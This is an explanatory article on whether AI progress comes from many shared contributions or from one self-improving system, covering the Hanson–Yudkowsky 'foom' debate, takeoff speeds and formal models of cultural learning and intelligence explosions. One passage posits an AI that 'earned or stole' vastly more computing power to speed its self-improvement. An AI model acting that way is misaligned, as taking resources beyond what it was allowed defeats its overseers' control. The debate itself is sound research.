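# Whether AI capability gains come from distributed cumulative learning or from single systems

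## The two accounts and how to tell them apart

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have become far more capable since the early 2010s, and researchers disagree about where the gains come from. According to the distributed account, AI capability grows mainly through improvements that many contributors make and share, much as other human technology has. According to the single-system account, it grows, or will grow, mainly within one AI system or project that improves itself, perhaps too fast for others to keep up. The answer affects forecasts of how quickly AI will advance and how many organizations will have the most capable systems.

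The dispute took its present shape in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a series of blog posts. Hanson expects many parties to share in the gains, while Yudkowsky expects one project to get far ahead of the others.

### The distributed account

A contributor can be a university group, a company, a hobbyist or an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps on its own). Each takes what others have made, changes it and passes it on. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates Hanson's version with the Industrial Revolution. Gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine led to the railroad, but industrialization didn't happen at any single moment.

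The distributed account is strong largely because a useful tool needs many separate insights. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson puts the number in the thousands and observes that they usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A project that cuts itself off from that community has to find all of them itself. Developers may also profit from sharing. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a world, which Yudkowsky thinks less likely, where a developer gains far more by selling an innovation to many AIs than by keeping it, so few innovations stay secret. Laggards in that world grow faster than leaders because they can easily import knowledge that the leaders had to discover.

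Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, not better individual brains, and that language models, which learn from the written record of human communication, continue the series. Their model is cumulative culture, in which each generation copies and adds to what earlier ones achieved, so that the whole exceeds what one individual could invent. They call the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself "almost certainly wrong". That is a lot of confidence to rest on a historical analogy, especially since the essay does not tally the sources of actual improvements to AI.

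According to the distributed account, a leading laboratory's next advance will rest heavily on other people's work, and other people will soon have the advance too. Someone who holds this account can still accept that some laboratories lead and that AI speeds up research.

### The single-system account

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion". In this process, now called recursive self-improvement, AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. A local takeoff, or "foom", is a rapid rise in capability confined to one system or project.

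Yudkowsky gives the clearest list of conditions under which gains would stay confined to one project. The leading projects are few and publish little. Their systems are built so differently that one project's improvements to its own code are of no use to another. The first project to reach self-sustaining improvement does so through an algorithmic advance it has not shared, and each gain then feeds the next before rivals can react. A competitor that was seven days behind at the start could end up far behind technologically. Yudkowsky compares this with human evolution, where the ancestors of humans kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic innovations never reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

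*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The account therefore does not require an isolated program rewriting its own code. A laboratory with thousands of employees could fit the account if the loop ran mainly inside it. The paper also cautions that more AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate such a cycle.

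### How developers make a model, and where an improvement can enter

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. In pretraining, the network predicts the next piece of text across a vast amount of writing, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program shifts the parameters toward whatever scored well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports that these later stages have begun to match and overtake pretraining as the largest user of computing power. After training, the parameters stay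 fixed, but a user can still get better answers by letting the model reason for longer or by giving it tools and documents.

One way to make a better model is to use more training compute, the number of calculations that go into training it. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 calculations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, as hardware got about 1.5 times cheaper each year and spending rose about 2.5 times. This growth fits neither account neatly, because a laboratory can buy more chips without borrowing anyone's idea or improving itself.

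Developers can also find better methods or better data. Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same performance for less training compute, and the factor by which the compute falls is the compute-equivalent gain. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of three to six times a year, and attribute the gains largely to the accumulation of many small changes. Those changes could come from many contributors or from one, so their number is not evidence for the distributed account. For example, if a hundred changes each reduce the compute needed by 1% and the reductions multiply, the requirement falls to about 37% of what it was (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.7, whether one laboratory found all the changes or each came from a different laboratory.

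The two accounts differ on whether improvements spread between developers. Researchers spread them by publishing papers and changing employers. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can start from a trained model. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, lets a follower learn from a leader's model without knowing how the leader built it.

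Distillation works just as well inside one laboratory, where a model can spend a long time on hard problems and its successor can then train on the results. Genewein and colleagues count this among three routes to recursive improvement. AI systems can write better code and designs for their successors, leave behind reusable data that save later effort, or divide up work and specialize. They liken the data route to human cultural evolution. A process with the main features of cultural learning could therefore run within one company, and whether its gains come from a single system depends largely on what counts as "one system".

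### What counts as one system

"Single system" can mean one model, with a single set of parameters handling a single request. It can also mean many copies of that model running at once, or one laboratory with its staff, computers and agents. In its broadest sense, it can mean the whole field.

Writers on both sides differ on what counts as a single system. Hanson, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), criticizes a version of local takeoff in which the unit is one AI system plus a small supporting team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale. Yudkowsky prefers the word "agency" to "agent" because it includes well-coordinated groups. Evans and colleagues look within the single model and report that reasoning models working through a hard problem generate something like a debate among several perspectives, which they call a "society of thought".

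Each of these choices is defensible, but taken to an extreme, it makes the question meaningless. If a debate inside one model counts as distributed, no reasoning model could be evidence against the distributed account. Similarly, a sufficiently coordinated world economy would count as a single system if any well-coordinated group counts as one agency.

In one hypothetical case, a company runs a thousand copies of a model. Each copy runs experiments on how to train the next model and writes notes that all the others can read. One copy finds a training-data filter that saves some compute. Another reads the note, combines the filter with a change to the training schedule, and records a larger saving. The company uses both changes in its next model and keeps them secret. Among the copies, this is a clear case of distributed learning, with copying, variation and a record that keeps the gains.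 In terms of parameters, only one model was involved. For the company it is self-improvement, and a rival sees a leader pulling ahead for reasons it cannot inspect. Across the field, whether the learning was distributed depends on where the copies' starting methods came from, since they may have absorbed them from published papers.

Something close to this has happened, although it produced a mathematical proof rather than a better AI. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company set groups of agents, all powered by one internal model, to work on famous open problems. The group that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, had around 10,000 agents working at once. Work on that problem took 2.7 million messages, and the answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started. The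 agents could communicate only within their own group, so OpenAI used its Codex software to collect the most useful insights from each group and feed them to others.

That is one system at the level of the company, but it looks different at the level of the field. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed the approach the agents used. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumors that others had solved two of the prize problems. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on a related problem, alleged that the company had learned of his team's progress and adopted its method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its public release. Even with a dated announcement and a published proof, people could not agree on how much OpenAI had drawn on outside work.

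For the question of where AI gains arise, the boundary between one developer and another still seems the best way to separate the two accounts. Copies of a model can easily read each other's notes, whereas a rival company has to wait for a paper, a leak, a departing employee or a released model. By this convention, the thousand copies passing notes belong to the single-system account, even if their work looks social from the inside.

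A thousand copies will usually find more than one copy simply because they search more, whether or not their notes help. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) therefore compares groups that have spent the same total resources. In the example, its test would compare the thousand copies with another thousand that cannot read one another's notes, and would count every token (the unit of text that a model processes) each group used, including the tokens spent on reading. The exchange itself would have added something only if the note-readers did better.

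### Four quantities on which the accounts differ

Finding out who originated an improvement means tracing the method back to whoever first made it work. Secret methods leave no trail, so a count based on papers will understate how many improvements originate inside closed laboratories.

One way to tell the two accounts apart is to look at how much of each developer's progress is borrowed. An advance can come from one developer and still be widely borrowed. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2017, and nearly all other developers then built on it. The distributed account emphasizes this kind of transfer between developers.

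The usual measure of how long a leader stays ahead is the lag, the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. A short lag does not prove copying, since two laboratories with similar chips and similar training might reach the same level independently. The gap between them can also change while the lag stays constant. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a follower six months behind has about a third of the leader's effective compute. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, the same follower would have a tenth.

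One way to tell the two accounts apart is to check whether the leading developer speeds up more than the others. The single-system account requires this, and the cause must be something the leader has that the others lack. Acceleration alone does little to distinguish the accounts, because all developers may speed up together if they can rent the same AI assistants.

| Quantity | Distributed account | Single-system account |
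|---|---|---|
| Who originated an improvement | Many developers, universities and individuals | Mostly the leading project, and increasingly its own AI |
| Borrowed share of progress | Large for everyone, including the leader | Small for the leader |
| How long a leader stays ahead | Briefly, because followers catch up cheaply | Long, or longer with each advance |
| Leader's pace relative to others | About equal, with followers often gaining | Rising as its AI takes on more of the research |

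The table shows the two accounts in their pure forms. Much of it comes from Yudkowsky's two extreme scenarios, and he warns that the dimensions on which they differ may not go together. For example, a leader might borrow half of its methods and still pull away if it combined them with a private advantage that kept growing. Heavy borrowing in the 2010s also does not count against the many proponents of the single-system account who think the decisive loop has only just started or has yet to start. If they are right, the evidence should appear first in the leader's relative pace. That makes relative pace the most informative of the four quantities, but it is probably also the hardest to measure because it depends on what happens inside closed laboratories.

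### Speed and smoothness are separate questions

Arguments about AI "takeoff" often conflate where progress happens, how fast it is, and whether it comes in jumps. The distributed account allows for fast progress. Hanson, its best-known defender, has modeled economies with machine intelligence and, according to Yudkowsky's summary, concluded that world output could double roughly every few months.

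Gradual progress need not be slow. *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a gradual takeoff may come sooner than an abrupt one, because developers would be using AI for AI research throughout. In an abrupt scenario, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end.

Capability can become concentrated without a jump. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold every year and everyone else's grows fivefold. After three years, the ratio of the leader's compute to everyone else's is eight times what it was at the start, even though no single month's growth was unusual. A jump can also raise every laboratory's capability at once, for example if a university group published a method that cut training costs by 90% and every laboratory adopted it by the end of the month.

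Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, separates some of the conditions that the classic foom scenario combines. He writes that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that broadly improve abilities and powerful techniques that one project keeps secret for long. Of these, only secrecy directly affects where the gains end up. A large, general advance that leaked within weeks would speed up the whole field and leave the leader's advantage about the same.

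## Theoretical arguments about where AI gains will arise

### Good's argument

The single-system account goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that people would never need to invent anything else.

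The definition guarantees that the machine can design a better one, but doesn't specify how much better. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the next one 2.5%, and the gain keeps halving. Even if this continues forever, the total gain is only a little over 20%. The missing premise is that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that one can design. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called this the "proportionality thesis".

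Good's argument also leaves open where an intelligence explosion would happen. If a hundred companies could rent the first ultraintelligent machine, all of them could use it to design the next. Anyone arguing for the single-system account has to explain why the gains would lead to further gains and why they would stay within one system.

### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky expects strong feedback because an AI could enlarge its own mind, speed it up and rewrite its basic algorithms. Humans reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers in those same fields, but could not use them to improve their brains in these ways. He therefore expects AI's growth curve to be much steeper than that of any human economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* repeats his example of minds running a million times faster than ours, which would live through the time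 from Socrates to Turing in about 21 hours. Yudkowsky doubts that such minds would still need a year and a half to develop the next generation of computer chips.

Self-improvement can lead to an explosion only if each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, can process its own code and become faster, but the gains stop there because a faster compiler is no better at finding further optimizations. Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares this to buying a single bond without reinvesting the interest.

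In a 2008 passage reproduced in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky argued that such a process would almost certainly either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM", since steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. This is probably the weakest step in his case, because growth could also be steady if something outside the loop set the pace, such as the time it takes to run experiments or build chip factories. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, answered that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. If he is right, many developers could have a weak version of the loop before anyone has a strong one.

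Yudkowsky argued that a small lead could grow because a self-improving system may come across large gains in hardware or understanding that its rivals have not reached. An AI that earned or stole access to ten thousand times more computing power might improve itself only ten times faster, but every later improvement to its code would then run on all of that hardware. He also expected a sharp acceleration once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers, well enough to rewrite the standard textbook.

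Yudkowsky had two main reasons to think that the gains would stay local. First, he considered one large mind more effective than many small ones. He argued that a thousand scientists exchanging words cannot match a single mind that has read all their papers and can connect the contents directly. Second, he thought that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. The AI projects of 2008 differed widely in design, and he saw no standard store of learned knowledge that one could buy and plug into a new system. In his debate with Hanson, he allowed that AIs built on the same architecture by the same programmers might be able to trade knowledge "with a fair amount of work".

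Yudkowsky declined to quantify his argument because he expected too many jumps and bottlenecks for a formula to predict. The argument therefore shows how a local takeoff could happen, but its likelihood depends on returns that nobody had measured. Der Spiegel (2026) quoted the AI company Anthropic as writing that systems capable of recursive self-improvement did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared."

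### Hanson's reply

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. The company would keep its best improvements to itself until its costs were low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that tools improve one another and that this contributes to growth. But he counted only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy, and he asked why anyone should expect the next to happen inside one firm.

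The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart set out a plan for a team that would build computer tools, use them to build better tools, and repeat. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools, and other people turned its ideas into the products that spread.

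Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools did not improve the team's minds. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would gain more from early wins than human tool-building teams do. The example shows that a head start and the right ideas are not always enough, but it cannot show what would happen if the tools themselves did the thinking.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closer to agreement on what makes one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. Hanson listed more than a dozen factors. Some widen the gap, such as unequal starting resources, early wins that make later ones easier, and quality that depends on a few crucial choices. Others narrow it, such as information leaks, shared standards, and dependence on one another for supplies. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added a few factors, including how differently the competitors have designed their systems and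 how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. They still disagreed about how strongly each factor would apply to AI.

Hanson expected information to leak and quality to depend on many small things. He thinks of intelligence as a large collection of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, with no central component that one project could upgrade. In the passage from his 2016 book that Muehlhauser quotes, he writes that overall architecture had mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research and that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware. He likens brains to cities and economies, where having many capable parts matters more than the overall plan. To become much better at everything, in his view, a project would have to improve thousands of components while the rest of the world was improving them too.

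Isolation would make this harder. A secretive company gives up the money it could earn for the next round by selling its improvements, as well as the chance to buy improvements from others. Hanson has also pointed out that feedback gives a project no advantage if it works about as well outside the project as inside. Better software may well help people write better software, but if everyone has it, all projects speed up.

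One reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the studies Hanson cites often support his points less firmly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson was also arguing against the idea that a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources could outpace everyone else. His argument has less force against a laboratory that already has a large share of the world's AI chips and researchers, because the rest of the world has fewer resources to compete with it.

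### How lumpy AI progress is

Hanson has since based much of his argument on what he calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few big advances rather than many small ones. A team that makes a big advance might jump well ahead, which is hard to do if all advances are small. *How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019) starts from Marx and Engels, who expected one monopolist to dominate each industry and these monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI was unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning.

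Yudkowsky and Hanson applied their views to AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky considered it strong evidence for his side, because discarding centuries of accumulated human knowledge had made the program play better. Hanson answered that a single big advance should barely change anyone's estimate of how big advances usually are, just as one big earthquake is little evidence about earthquakes in general, though two big advances in a row would have impressed him more.

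Hanson also suggested measuring lumpiness by how concentrated citations are. In most academic fields, a few papers receive a large share of the citations, and the pattern is nearly identical across fields after adjusting for the average number of citations. If AI research were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated, and Hanson predicted that they would not be. He noted that the test could fail because researchers might cite papers according to their rank within the field, which would produce the same pattern however large the top advance was. Citations also don't capture work that laboratories keep secret.

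Capability can jump suddenly even if every contribution is small. Physicists and engineers solved the problems of the atomic bomb one by one, and for years their work produced no explosive yield, until they had solved them all and could build a bomb that yielded about 20 kilotons. AI could have a similar threshold, in which case the project that solved the last problems would get the jump even if most of the earlier solutions came from elsewhere.

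### How the predictions have held up

Eighteen years later, some of Hanson and Yudkowsky's predictions can be checked. Hanson looks better on those most directly about where gains arise, though by less than a simple count might suggest.

He was most clearly right about standardization. He expected AI designs to converge as the field matured, as most technologies do, making it easier for improvements to spread. Nearly all leading language models now use some version of the transformer, so an improvement made for one is often useful for the others. Yudkowsky had expected incompatible designs to keep improvements from spreading.

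The answer is less clear for learned knowledge than for methods. Developers can attach a language model to a vision model, and they can sometimes merge two models by averaging their parameters, but merging usually works only if both descend from the same partly trained model. Two companies that train their models separately cannot combine them this way, and developers still train many new models largely from scratch. Distillation avoids this problem by training one model to imitate another's outputs instead of combining their parameters. Yudkowsky was right that minds with separate histories would be hard to join directly, but he gave too little weight to how much one could learn from another's answers.

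Hanson also did better on computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a roughly human-level mind if someone knew how to program it. Hanson thought that progress came mostly when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously, which is close to how the deep learning boom of the 2010s began. In Yudkowsky's defense, the hardware would have been much less useful without the transformer and other new methods, which people in 2008 would still have had to invent even with today's chips.

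Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on what kind of AI would succeed. He argued that an AI could not match people at something like biology research without a general mind that could learn many other jobs, just as an economy could not make toasters and nothing else. He understood Hanson to be describing a market of specialized AIs that traded skills, none of them more competent overall than a person. Today's leading models are generalists. Hanson also admired Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, while Yudkowsky dismissed it. Language models have since learned far more from text than Cyc gained through manual entry.

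Hanson's record on timing is poor. He told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away, and thought computer emulations of scanned human brains were somewhat more likely to come first. Emulations still look distant, while AI has advanced much faster than his forecast implied.

It is harder to judge who was right about whether AI needs accumulated human knowledge. Hanson thought it would, and language models do depend on enormous amounts of human writing. AlphaGo Zero learned without human examples, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most real-world problems lack. The judgment also depends heavily on which remarks from a debate of several hundred pages count as predictions. The main disagreement, over whether one project will pull far ahead of the others once AI does most of the research, remains untested.

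### Intelligence and culture

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, based his case for the distributed account on the nature of intelligence in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence comes from a brain working together with a body, an environment and a culture, and that most of what people can do depends on language, tools and institutions that others created. In his view, a better brain in the same surroundings would soon meet limits that it could not overcome by thinking. Chollet added that science already improves itself by producing tools for doing more science, but that this has not led to explosive progress.

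Yudkowsky replied that surroundings cannot be the whole explanation, because other animals gain very little from living among people. How much a mind gains from a culture depends partly on the mind, and a better mind might gain far more from ours than we do. Chollet's and Yudkowsky's points both seem right. Chollet's makes it unlikely that an AI could advance far in isolation, but a leading laboratory has the internet, a large staff and millions of users.

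In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Levy (2016) develops the cultural argument in more detail. He separates raw problem-solving ability from the power to change the world, and credits most of that power to cumulative culture. One of his examples is the British expedition whose two ships got stuck in the ice off King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. The crews were experienced and well equipped, but they all died. The Netsilik Inuit lived there using clothing, snow houses and hunting methods that no individual could have invented. About fifty years later, the explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived, because the Netsilik taught him.

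If that is how people became powerful, a machine that merely thinks better than they do might be much less powerful than Good supposed. Levy argues that reading everything people have written would not be enough for an AI, because the world keeps changing and the AI would keep needing new culture. But he accepts that AIs could build their own culture. Alongside the "intelligence ratchet" in Good's argument, he describes a "cultural ratchet", in which AIs retain one another's innovations and perhaps learn to accumulate them more efficiently than people do.

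At that point the argument no longer favors the distributed account, because Levy's AIs could all belong to one company. He argues that they would still have a reason to stay connected to everyone else, because groups reason better when their members disagree. People are better at finding faults in other people's theories than in their own, so a mixed group examines more possibilities. Levy thinks this would give AIs a reason to want people to flourish, and that the AIs' innovations would tend to spread to us. He admits that none of this is decisive, since AIs might be able to simulate the diversity they need.

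In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large AI models are better understood as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets or bureaucracies, than as individual minds. Such a model gives people a new way to use what others have written, and on this view it should keep improving only as long as people keep adding something worth learning. This view describes pretraining well. It fits reinforcement learning less well, a growing stage of training in which a model can find solutions to programming or mathematics problems that nobody has written down.

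Who controls the technology also matters. Everyone who has posted an explanation online may have contributed to a language model, but one company can own the model, so having many contributors does not mean that the gains will be spread among many developers.

### Whether past explosions predict the next one

Evans, one of the four, makes a stronger forecast with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas. They expect the next intelligence explosion to be "plural, social" because the previous ones were. They point out that primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, that language let knowledge build up over generations, and that writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member could do alone. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They envision an AI agent with a hard problem copying itself, giving each copy part of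 the work and then combining the results.

Even if this history is right, it may not apply to AI. Nobody could copy a mind, double the size of a brain or edit its algorithms, so the only way to get more thinking done was to involve more people. The success of social methods when there were no others is weak evidence about what happens when others exist. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to Hanson's use of past growth rates on similar grounds, arguing that past eras of growth are a guide to the next one only if the mechanism behind them is still at work.

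The conclusion also depends on which historical cases are chosen. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano's examples include the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, while Yudkowsky prefers nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' airplane. There are so few cases, and so many ways to choose them, that either side can find a pattern to support its view. Hanson himself noted an early exception to sharing, since the form of life from which we all descend seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors.

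An intelligence explosion could be social without being distributed across many organizations. The agents that Evans and colleagues describe could all belong to one company. Language and writing likewise helped people within a group pool what they knew, sometimes at the expense of other groups.

Hanson's version of the historical argument is stronger because it includes a cause. He thinks the transitions to farming and industry left competitors less unequal than earlier transitions had, mainly because information leaked much more easily by then, in part through shared standards. This is a reason to expect the same of AI only if AI methods also leak, so how quickly methods now move between laboratories matters more than the history.

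### Copies that pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has often pointed out that copies of an AI model can learn together in a way that people cannot. Suppose a thousand copies of a model start with identical parameters. Each copy processes different material and computes how its parameters should change. A program then averages the thousand changes and applies the result to every copy. The copies are identical again, and each has learned something from all of the material. No two brains have the same connections, so people have to teach each other in words, which is much slower.

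Developers already train large models in roughly this way, with many processors handling different data at the same time. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he thought models could not yet learn well on the job, and considered what would happen if they could. Copies of a model would work throughout the economy, each would learn the skills of its own workplace, and the developer would combine what they had learned. One model could end up with experience of nearly every occupation. Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thought it could happen even if AI never took over AI research.

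This scenario resembles the distributed account, and Hanson's view of how useful tools develop, because the knowledge comes from millions of workplaces, mostly in small pieces, and a model used only in a laboratory would not get it. But the insights all go into a single set of parameters, and a rival with a separately trained model cannot average them into its own. The developer with the most users would learn the most, which would improve its model and attract more users. Its lead could grow much as Yudkowsky expected, even if the system never redesigned itself.

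By the convention of drawing the line between developers, this counts mostly as a single-system process, but that classification understates how much the developer would depend on outsiders. A hospital or a bank might refuse to let a model keep what it learned there, or might split its work among several suppliers, and rivals could distill the pooled model by training on its answers. Copies constantly averaged together would also tend to share blind spots, so they would lack some of the disagreement that Levy considers valuable. Letting them learn separately for longer would preserve more variety, but the developer can merge them less reliably as their parameters drift apart.

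## Mathematical models of cumulative culture and of self-improvement

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued mostly in words, but two kinds of mathematical models bear on their disagreement. Anthropologists have modeled how the number of people who learn from one another affects what a population can do, and economists have modeled what happens to progress when the products of research begin to do research themselves.

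### How imperfect copying can raise a group's skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) presents a model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, a reading of the record that other researchers dispute. In the model, N people practice a skill such as net-making, and each learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Copying is hard, so most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a few end up better through luck or a useful mistake. The next learners copy the best of those few, so the group can improve over time.

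Henrich models the learners' results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail toward high skill. The curve peaks α below the best net-maker's skill, and β measures how widely the results spread. The long tail raises the average result above the most common one by εβ, where ε is about 0.577, so the average learner falls short of the best net-maker by α − εβ.

Choosing whom to copy can make up for this loss. Among N people whose skills follow the same curve, the best exceeds the average by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is the gain minus the loss:

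change in average skill = β ln N − (α − εβ) = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Average skill rises if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − ε). For a skill with α/β = 8, the critical population is about 1,670. Average skill rises by about 0.87β per generation in a group of 4,000 learners and falls by about 0.5β in a group of 1,000. An easier skill, with α/β = 5, needs only about 83 learners, so both groups would get better at it. A shrinking population can therefore lose its most difficult techniques while its simple ones continue to improve.

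More variation in the results (a larger β) gives the next generation better people to copy. Adding learners also helps, but every additional learner helps less than the last. Each doubling of N adds 0.69β to the gain per generation, whether the group grows from 1,000 to 2,000 or from one million to two million. Henrich also considered learners who sometimes copy their parents instead of the best person. This slows both improvement and decline but doesn't change the critical population.

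The effect of population size depends heavily on the Gumbel distribution's long upper tail. If skills followed a normal distribution, cutting the population from 4,000 to 1,000 would lower the best person's expected skill by about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 1.1 under the Gumbel. Henrich got similar results with a logistic distribution, but its upper tail has nearly the same shape as the Gumbel's, so this was a weak test of whether the result holds for other distributions.

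He also assumed that everyone can find and copy the best person. Baldini, in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, points out that the original model does not separate the size of a population from its density or from the size of each learner's network. Someone who can watch only 50 net-makers gains little from living among 4,000 of them. Likewise, the number of AI laboratories should matter less than the number whose methods a researcher can see.

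### Copying accurately and copying blindly

Other models focus on how accurately people copy. In 2010 Magnus Enquist and colleagues modeled a trait that people can acquire only from others. They found that it survives only if the chance of learning it from one teacher, multiplied by the number of teachers, is greater than 1. Suppose a learner picks up the trait from a knowledgeable teacher 90% of the time. With one teacher each, about 35% of the population still has the trait after ten generations, and it eventually disappears. With two teachers each, the trait settles at about 99% of the population.

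In 2012, Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland simulated a population that could invent, modify, combine and lose traits. The amount of culture that accumulated depended mostly on the ratchet, the retention of improvements through faithful copying. Slightly more accurate copying led to much more accumulated culture, whereas the rate of entirely new invention made little difference. Combining traits mattered more than inventing or modifying them.

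Developers can copy an AI model's parameters exactly, so in Henrich's terms both α and β are zero. This removes the risk of decline, but it also means that no copy ever exceeds the original. Variation has to come from elsewhere, such as experiments or further training. A rival trying to reconstruct an unpublished method from hints is much more like Henrich's net-makers.

More copying doesn't guarantee that a population does better. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modeled a changing environment in which some people work out the best behavior for themselves and others copy someone at random. If the right behavior is worth 10 points and working it out takes away 4, people who work it out end up with 6. Copiers avoid that loss, but the behavior they copy may be out of date. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have just worked out the answer, so they average more than 6.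 They therefore become more common and increasingly copy one another. This continues until only 60% of copiers get the right behavior and they also average 6, which is what everyone would get if nobody copied.

Rogers's paradox, as this result became known, depends on people who copy blindly and improve nothing. The learners in Henrich's model avoid it because they choose whom to copy and sometimes surpass that person. The nearest parallel in AI is a company that only distills a leader's models. This saves the company money, but a field of such companies would advance no faster than the leader alone.

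### The equation for self-improvement

The population in Henrich's model has a fixed size, so its skill changes by the same amount each generation. Better AI software can enlarge the population of researchers. If a model needs half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Economists who study this feedback usually start from an equation for the level of software, A, and the research effort that goes into it, R:

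growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−δ)

Here c is a constant and λ is the return to parallel effort. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps must wait for others. The exponent δ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With δ = 0.5, each doubling of A slows further progress by about 30% for the same effort.

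Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−δ), so it rises over time if λ/δ is greater than 1 and falls if it is less. This ratio, the returns to research, is roughly the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives an example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose ideas get harder to find so quickly that the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four need 4.5 months to write 18, so each doubling takes 50% longer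 than the one before.

If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months and the third a little over one. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. In both cases λ is 1, because the researchers never duplicate one another's work. The value of δ is about 1.58 in the first case and 0.58 in the second, which gives returns of about 0.63 and 1.7.

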